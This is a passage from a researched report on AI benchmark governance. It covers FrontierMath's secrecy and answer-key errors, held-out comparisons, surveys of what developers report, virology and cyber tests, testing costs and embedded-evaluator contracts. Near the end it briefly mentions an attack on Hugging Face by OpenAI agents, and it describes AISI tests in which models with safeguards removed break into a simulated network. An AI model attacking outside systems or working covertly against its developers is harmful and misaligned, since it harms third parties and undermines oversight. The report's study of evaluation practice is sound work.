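Others worried more that a company could use the benchmark to guide model development, which such a promise might not cover. A company that holds the answers can score small experimental models as often as it likes and keep whatever changes raise the score, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities, and would have objected to giving a developer a benchmark to optimize for. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the benefit of informing the public about AI progress probably outweighed any harm from speeding it up.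 OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Epoch AI promised to disclose its sponsors in future. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, it stated in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, and that Epoch AI had signed no confidentiality agreement.

### Two scores for o3

Epoch AI published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*. The public version of the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the higher figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did far more computing on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score.

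Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, given the model more computing power, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI might have used an early set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole difference. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the early 180, the score on that set would be only 16%. The released model also used less computing power than the one OpenAI demonstrated, which probably accounts for much of the rest. But because so much changed at once, the comparison can't show whether OpenAI's access to the solutions helped.

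### Accessible and held-out problems

A better way to check whether access affects results is to compare one model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three OpenAI models.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from March 2026, gives the fullest results. By then, OpenAI had all 290 questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 questions, with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20 entirely. The table adds results for GPT-5.2 Pro from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and for GPT-5 Pro from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The counts for Tiers 1–3 are calculated from rounded percentages.

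| Model | Problems | Solved, accessible | Solved, held out | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.2 |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems in Tier 4. If access made no difference and the two sets were equally hard, those 18 would be scattered at random among the 48, and an average of 7.5 would fall in the held-out set. In 3.5% of the possible arrangements, 11 or more of the solved problems fall in the held-out set, and results at least as unlikely in the other direction make up another 3.3%. So p is 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

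If OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions, they should have done better on the accessible problems, but in Tier 4 they did worse. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair. The three Tier 4 results are not independent, though, because related models took the same 48 problems and probably solved many of the same ones. The held-out problems may also be easier than the accessible ones.

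In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the accessible problems than on the holdout set, as we would expect if access helped. Epoch AI chose this holdout set at random, so the two groups should differ in difficulty only by chance. But the result is consistent with anything from a 4-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the accessible problems.

Holdout sets this small can reliably reveal only very large differences. For groups of m and n problems and a success rate of r, the standard error of the difference is √(r(1−r)(1/m + 1/n)). At a 50% success rate, that is 7.6 percentage points for Tiers 1–3 and 14.6 for Tier 4. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, which is 21 points in Tiers 1–3 and about 40 in Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, a true advantage of 10 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the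 time. Bordt and colleagues produced a 16-point advantage by leaking four copies of a test to their largest model, and an advantage of that size would be missed more than 40% of the time.

A larger holdout set would help only modestly. If Epoch AI withheld half the solutions in Tiers 1–3, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would fall from 21 points to 16. It would need more than 1,500 problems in each half to detect a five-point advantage.

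The comparison also can't detect an advantage that affects both groups equally. OpenAI has the questions for the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so its staff could solve them or collect training material on the same topics, which would raise scores in both groups. In Tier 4, Epoch AI keeps the held-out questions to itself until it tests a model, but it entered them into the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro, so OpenAI's servers had received them by the time of GPT-5.4 Pro. Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiments, described earlier, suggest that training on questions without answers helps little, but OpenAI has the means to work out some of the answers.

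Models from companies without access would make a useful control. If a Google model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out part of Tier 4 than on the rest, that would suggest the held-out problems are easier. Any remaining difference between the two companies' gaps would then be a better estimate of how much access helps. Epoch AI could publish these figures without revealing any problems.

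A developer does not need access to the problems to get a high score. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, five more than GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the system's developers did not see the problems. However, the system had no limit on how much computing it could use, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro is not fair.

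### Errors in 42% of the problems

All these scores came from a benchmark with many wrong or ambiguous problems. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

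Earlier estimates of the error rate were much lower. When they announced the benchmark, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) lists the estimate at release as 7%. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but it assumed a rate of 10% as a precaution.

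A random sample should have given roughly the right error rate if the reviewers had caught the errors in it. If the sample had the same error rate as was later found in the whole set, the reviewers missed about seven of every eight errors. That is understandable, because the problems can take an expert days to solve and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may accept a mistaken step in it.

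Some errors came to light when models got good enough for their answers to cast doubt on the answer key. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading program and one in the question. After Epoch fixed them, the model got credit for both problems, which account for four percentage points of its 31% score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced on 11 May 2026 that a systematic AI-assisted review had since flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Human reviewers then checked the dataset. The final count of flawed problems was higher than the number first flagged, so the later checks must have added more problems than they cleared.

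Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised every model's score but left the rankings similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Like leaked tests, the faults distorted scores more than rankings, but they made models look less capable than they were.

The faults also undermine some conclusions that Epoch AI drew from the old version. In October 2025 it calculated that models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and estimated that repeated attempts would never get them past 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it judged that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond current models. But about 43% of the problems in those tiers turned out to be faulty. If none of these had been solvable, models could have solved at most about 57%, the share they had already solved. Some probably were solvable,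 so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models may just have had wrong answers in the key.

The comparison between accessible and held-out problems has the same weakness. If 15 of the 28 accessible problems in Tier 4 had been unsolvable and all the held-out ones had been solvable, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 54% of the solvable accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Such an uneven split is unlikely, but a milder one could account for part of the 30-point gap. Epoch AI could settle this by publishing the same comparison for the corrected version.

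### Did secrecy delay the discovery?

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a natural comparison because it appeared two months after FrontierMath and its questions are public. It has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and was puzzled by some of the official answers. Using human experts and AI tools, it found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The result was circulating by 29 July 2025, when a recording of bohaska (2025), *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, appeared. The Decoder's *Nearly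 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

HLE's organisers disputed the size of the problem but not its existence. They checked a health-focused subset and estimated the rate at 18%, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Others could revise the benchmark without the owners' permission. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, and in February 2026 *HLE-Verified* offered a further revision, which classified faults separately in the questions, answers and worked solutions.

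Outsiders exposed HLE's errors about six months after its release. The scale of FrontierMath's errors became public after 18 months, and only because Epoch AI, its maker, checked for them. Secrecy probably explains part of the delay. Outside mathematicians could not check the 5% or 7% estimate, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to send the problems to an independent auditor. Wider scrutiny might also have caught weaknesses other than wrong answers. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author had never heard of the preprint.

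But the two benchmarks differ in other ways. Anyone with access to a library can look up a claim about chemistry, whereas checking a FrontierMath solution may take a specialist days. AI reviewers also improved greatly between the two audits. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that modern tests have become too complex for human checkers to catch their faults reliably, and they built an AI system that audits each task. An owner can use such a system on a secret test too, but would have to give any commercial model it used both the questions and the answer key.

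FrontierMath's public sample problems also show that publishing a problem doesn't guarantee its errors will be found quickly. The first contained a formula that made no sense, which a reader reported only after about four months. Another had a wording error that Epoch AI didn't fix until January 2026, after several models had correctly answered the question as written and been marked wrong. Errors can last much longer. A study posted on 1 December 2026 found 63 wrong answers in MMLU, public since 2020, by looking for questions on which models agreed with each other but not with the answer key (EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the method).

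Epoch AI could use the 12 problems it removed to test how much outsiders could have helped find faults. These problems are no longer useful as secret questions, so Epoch AI could give the original versions to mathematicians, mixed with sound problems of similar difficulty, and record how many faults they found and how long it took. It would first have to ask OpenAI for permission to use the problems OpenAI owns.

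OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark, according to a November 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI has begun to audit other organisations' tests through Benchmark Reviews, a project Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. One of Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks uses problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which are listed on a public website. More than half of the problems listed there are unsolved, and the unsolved ones have no answer key that a sponsor could see in advance.

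## Surveys of which risks are measured, by whom and at what cost

OpenAI wanted a hard mathematics test and paid for FrontierMath. If most tests come about this way, a risk that no customer cares about may never be tested. But a risk can also go untested because nobody knows how to measure it, or because the questions would be dangerous to share. Counting what developers and outsiders measure is a useful first step in telling these reasons apart.

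### Seven social impacts in 186 release reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) surveyed evaluations of the social effects of AI models in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They read what developers had published at the release of 186 models, plus 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained results from both. The researchers looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

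Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each dimension. A report got 0 if it contained nothing on the dimension, 1 for a vague assurance, such as that the developer checks for bias, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand or reproduce it. For environmental and financial costs, a report could earn 1 point for technical details that would let a reader estimate the cost, such as the type of chip. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

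The study leaves out joint evaluations, in which a developer works with an outside body such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), because these mostly concern other risks, such as biological weapons. So a developer with a low score may still test heavily for catastrophic risks. The study also provides little information about the secret tests used for those risks.

The averages below follow from the study's quarterly figures. The last column counts each model in each outside source separately.

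| Dimension | Release reports with any information | Average score, all reports | Average score where reported | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 0.54 | 1.2 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 0.66 | 1.6 | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 0.72 | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.70 | 2.1 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.28 | 1.6 | 162 |
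| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0 |

Even on sensitive content, half the reports included nothing. Google had the highest average, at 1.30, while OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. All three of xAI's releases scored zero on every dimension. Some of the researchers work at Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which also release models, but there is no sign that they favoured their employers, which averaged 0.43 and 0.61 respectively.

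Third parties concentrated on sensitive content even more than developers did, and it accounts for about half of their roughly 2,700 results. The search method may exaggerate this, because the researchers used five keywords for sensitive content, including the broad word "harm", and only two for financial costs.

Reuel and colleagues report that developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The 0.77 includes results that developers published after release, and the release reports alone average 0.56. Developers also get a zero for any topic they don't report on, such as privacy, while an outside paper on bias isn't marked down for leaving privacy out. Where developers reported anything, they averaged 1.7. So a little more than half of the gap between release reports and third-party work comes from topics that developers didn't report on, and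 the rest from less detailed reporting. Reuel and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from third parties, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method.

They write that the gap persists in all seven dimensions. For data and moderation labour, however, they had no third-party results to compare, and their estimate of the gap is close to zero and very uncertain. Outsiders can't find out what a developer pays the people who label its training data, although they can test its chatbot for stereotypes.

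### Reporting over time and what developers said about it

Environmental reporting has declined the most. The average score was about 1.5 for models released through 2022, about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and 0.23 in the first nine months of 2025. Some of this decline reflects a change in who releases models, since academic and nonprofit developers reported environmental costs much more fully than companies did. But reporting also got worse within some companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

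The average for bias reporting was about 1.0 through 2022, then fell to 0.87 in 2023 and 0.58 in 2024. It rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023. That quarter has only 11 models, so the recovery may not last, but it makes the decline in bias reporting less certain than that in environmental reporting.

In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people involved in developing or evaluating models, to find out how developers choose what to report. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject was touchy and they didn't want to look bad.

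Interviewees also said that good tests don't exist for most of the seven dimensions, that designing new ones takes a lot of time, and that nonprofits lack the staff. Sensitive content was easier to define and fitted what companies already worried about. One interviewee said that businesses focus on toxic output because it is part of their usual approach to managing risk, whereas unequal performance is less likely to embarrass them.

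Ten interviews can't establish how common any of these motives is, especially as few people from outside Europe and North America responded. But they suggest that company reports don't reliably show how much testing is done. One interviewee said that sensitive content gets "very intensive evaluation" at OpenAI and Anthropic, yet those companies' reports scored an average of only about 1.3 out of 3 on that topic. The survey can't show whether a company never ran a test or ran it without publishing the result.

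### Virology questions for approved researchers

Tests for dangerous biological knowledge are mostly outside Reuel and colleagues' survey, and access to them works very differently. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, about what to do when a laboratory experiment with viruses goes wrong. Scientists with or working towards a doctorate in virology wrote and tested the questions.

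*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The model outperformed 94% of the experts when compared with each on only the questions in that expert's specialty. SecureBio has since reported, on a public dashboard covering nine model companies and more than a dozen measures, that leading models in general have surpassed its expert baselines.

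SecureBio gives the VCT questions free of charge to organisations with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export restrictions. Universities, governments and model developers can apply. SecureBio screens applicants because the answers are practical advice on working with viruses. A public copy would help someone trying to spread a disease and would also end up in the training data of future models. A leak of FrontierMath would spoil the test but wouldn't put anyone in physical danger.

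Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists this test among the three publicly described biology benchmarks most common in labs' evaluations, along with parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from FutureHouse. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on SecureBio's virology questions in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model. OpenAI's cards also gave results on unpublished laboratory questions from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and on a set OpenAI had adapted from LAB-Bench. Of these three sets, the adapted one has a source that any biologist could look up, because FutureHouse put most of LAB-Bench online.

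Other biology tests are less accessible than the VCT. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions several non-public benchmarks, including one called World Class Bio. The public can follow scores on such tests over time but can't judge the quality of the questions. This is a real concern, since Humanity's Last Exam contained wrong answers. SecureBio could address it without releasing the questions by having independent virologists recheck a random sample. If they rechecked 60 of the 322 VCT questions and found 18% of the answers wrong, they would know the overall error rate to within about nine percentage points.

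The AI industry partly funded the VCT, which tests its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, supported the test's development through the AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. This suggests that developers will pay to measure a risk they have publicly promised to watch. The result gives little reason to think the sponsors wanted a reassuring test, since it showed one of their models outscoring the experts on a dangerous skill.

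### Break-ins on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, itself, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results. In AISI's earlier tests, the designers deliberately left a way in, but this time they tried to leave none. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had also undergone a security design review.

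OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the report. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI disclosed that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, as though an attacker already had a foothold, though the models still had no passwords. The result is good evidence that the two Astra models can take over a well-protected network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The error probably doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantage. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

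The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no security staff watching for intruders. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse this kind of work. An outside group with the same network still couldn't recreate those conditions, because only OpenAI can provide these models without safeguards.

Nobody outside AISI could have found the setup error. Tests by the security company Irregular present a similar difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Irregular also helped build some of AISI's earlier cyber tasks.

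Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Oddly, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular may have too few challenges at each level for the percentages to be reliable, or it may have misjudged the difficulty of some. It has a good reason not to publish the challenges, since they could reveal unfixed flaws, but without them outsiders can't determine the cause.

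The two organisations agree that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. They used different tasks, so this is a partial replication, though a weaker one because Irregular has worked on AISI's tests.

### Who can get an AILuminate grade

AILuminate, the chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, covers everyday hazards. MLCommons lists 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. If MLCommons divides the 12,000 hidden prompts for each language evenly, each category gets about 1,000, which is enough to measure a 1% failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

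Only MLCommons can produce an official grade. It does so at a developer's request, for a price it doesn't list. Anyone else may quote a grade that MLCommons has published.

The grade is also relative because, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, it compares a model's number of unsafe replies with those of the best small open models. A chatbot that gives 60 unsafe replies would look good if the reference models gave 120, but ordinary if they also gave 60. Outsiders can write new prompts from the published list of hazards, but they may not get the same grade without the private grading model.

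The table compares access to these tests for someone who works for neither the owner nor the developer.

| Test | Owner | Who may run it | Access price | Repeat? | Audit? | Replicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | Approved organisations | Free | If approved | If approved | Yes, with virologists |
| Zero Energy | AISI | AISI | Not on sale | No | No | Only with a new network |
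| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Irregular | Not published | No | No | With newly found flaws |
| AILuminate official | MLCommons | MLCommons, on request | Not listed | No | No | Yes, but not the exact grade |
| AILuminate offline practice | MLCommons | Licensed users | None listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Access fees and running costs

None of the tests in the table has a published fee that would keep a university out. The owners of the VCT and Zero Energy instead restrict who may use them. The VCT is free to groups that qualify, and a university can't buy access to Zero Energy at any price. Fees charged by vendors such as Vals AI may exclude academics, but outsiders can't tell how often because these vendors negotiate their prices privately.

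Running an ordinary question-and-answer test is cheap. If a model's replies to 12,000 prompts average 500 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, the whole set costs $150. Testing agents costs more because they may work for hours on one task. Thesis9 reports that in AISI's test, the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs at those prices would cost about $2,000 and $5,100.

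In 2025 a Princeton-led team, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compared nine models on nine benchmarks. Each run cost less than $2 on average, but the total is still large for a research group without special funding.

The cost also depends on how small a difference the group wants to detect. Zero Energy's results were so lopsided that four runs of each model could have been enough, since four successes by one and four failures by the other would be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 60%, a group would need about 390 runs of each model, which would cost roughly $130,000 at $168 a run. With $10,000, a group could find out whether a model can do something dangerous at all, but not whether a new safeguard has made it slightly less likely to succeed.

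Much larger sums appear in discussions of benchmark costs. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. This was the cost of setting a record, and a researcher who only wanted to measure the model could have spent less by giving it less time on each puzzle, though the score would have been lower.

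Building a test can cost far more than running it. Scale AI paid about $180,000 for GSM1k, and AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. Academics who wanted to replicate an agent test that is kept secret would have to pay both to build their own version and to run it. Judging by the published figures, these costs exclude university groups more than access fees do.

### Why some risks go unmeasured

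Access fees are a poor explanation for the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found. A developer doesn't need to buy a test to report its electricity use or its data labellers' wages, yet 92% of release reports omitted labour, and environmental reporting has fallen sharply. Free tests were also becoming more plentiful. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023, with 15 more datasets in the first two months of 2024. Developers' average score for bias still fell that year.

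Privacy results may well be lacking because privacy is hard to measure, and researchers still disagree about how to test for leaks of personal information. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the fall in environmental reporting, since developers had already shown that they could produce these reports. A loss of interest or a fear of bad publicity fits that decline better.

Commercial demand and ease of measurement would both lead developers to test for sensitive content, because a chatbot's racist reply embarrasses its developer and is easy to recognise. The same is true of the hazards in AILuminate, which all appear in what a chatbot writes. Unequal performance is more useful for telling the two explanations apart. A developer can measure it by running one test in several languages, but a poor result in Swahili is unlikely to get press coverage in California. Only 35% of release reports covered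 unequal performance, compared with 50% for sensitive content. This slightly favours commercial demand as the explanation, though the comparison rests on two dimensions.

Regulation probably matters as well. Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research service, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks. Under the Act, benchmarks are also meant to help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure. Companies therefore have a legal reason to test for cybersecurity that they lack for stereotypes. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use for regulators, but not for the public. If developers now have those figures and still don't publish them, that would be further evidence that measurement isn't the obstacle.

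Biology and cyber tests show that a risk can be measured despite secrecy if someone with money wants to know the answer. Developers helped pay for the VCT, and the British government paid for Zero Energy. Neither has built anything comparable for the working conditions of data labellers. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this, since a government has good reason to worry more about an engineered virus than about an omission from a release report.

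Benchmarks can also narrow what researchers study even when they are free. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that a top score brings prestige, citations and trust, and that these rewards go increasingly to well-funded companies as competitive models become more expensive to build. Smaller groups then have to work on the problems that the leading benchmarks measure or risk being ignored. Kraft and others earlier found that several of 20 question-answering benchmarks had too many questions about men and Western places. Branford and Kraft's argument is plausible but conceptual, and they don't compare fields with and without dominant benchmarks.

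None of these studies isolates the effect of access fees. Reuel and colleagues didn't record what each test cost, and their survey was least likely to include the tests most likely to require a fee. A funder could measure the effect by recruiting research groups that want to evaluate AI models and randomly assigning them to receive free licences to commercial tests, computing credits, both or neither. A year later, the funder would count the risks that each group had measured. If the groups with licences measured more risks than those without, fees had been limiting their work. If only the computing credits made a difference, cheaper licences would do little to widen the range of risks that groups measure.

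## Evaluators' contracts and who may publish results

A developer can control much of an evaluation without owning any of the questions. The AI Security Institute owns Zero Energy, for example, but it could test the two Astra models without their safeguards only because OpenAI supplied them that way.

Suppose the company behind the food-aid test wants to examine a chatbot before its release. The developer can choose this company or one with a gentler reputation. It can grant access for two weeks or six months, and decline to renew it after a bad report. The contract may let the developer read the draft, cut passages it considers confidential, or refuse to approve the report. It may also bar the testers from working for a rival at the same time, which makes them more dependent on one client and stops them from comparing the two developers. The testing company keeps its questions and answer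 key throughout.

Developers have legitimate reasons for some of these terms. A report on a model's hacking skills may contain details that criminals could use, and a developer that reads the draft can correct factual errors. But readers usually see only the final version and may not know that a contract kept something out, as happened when Epoch AI first announced FrontierMath.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

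In embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside an AI company and examine its internal models, records and practices. The main argument for it is that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but many risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, made this argument in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) and recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

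The leading companies had just promised something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

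On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, set out what it thought such promises should mean. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies, keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
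2. Each company should host several evaluation organisations and let them publicise their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak freely to the company's board.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

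Many signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence from such a scheme. But the conditions would also restrict some of them, because the first excludes evaluators that do other significant business with frontier AI companies. The chief executive of Vals AI signed in a personal capacity, although Vals AI would probably not qualify to evaluate any lab that buys its licences.

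On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources, who were familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The parties had discussed having the companies' employees observe the evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

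Another person told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, rivals would like to know how fast a company's models are improving, and so would anyone worried about losing control of AI. An evaluator and a company could therefore disagree about a redaction without either trying to hide a bad result.

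According to the Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

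These replies confirm part of the story, so it doesn't rest only on anonymous sources. A right to approve a new firm's report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, even if Anthropic intends it to be temporary. A new firm also has less reputation to lose and needs the contract more, so it's less likely to resist.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced in September, was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture had announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. That partnership looks like the kind of other significant business that the Forum's first condition excludes.

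### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. The other two are Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

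Transluce published its terms, so they are unusually easy to check. It will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. The table compares the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with the Forum's conditions.

| Subject | Forum's condition | Transluce's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Nothing that depends on the findings | None, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
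| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, tests and records. OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Time-limited, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
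| Board | Prompt, unfiltered communication | A board committee receives the unredacted findings |

The agreement is stricter about payment than the Forum's condition. It's much looser about redaction, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, which is the reason for embedding one. The ban on results about internal models also excludes some of the information that outsiders would find hardest to get themselves.

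Transluce keeps editorial control in other respects. It can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Nobody outside the organisation makes the final decision, though OpenAI describes the committee as independent. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends.

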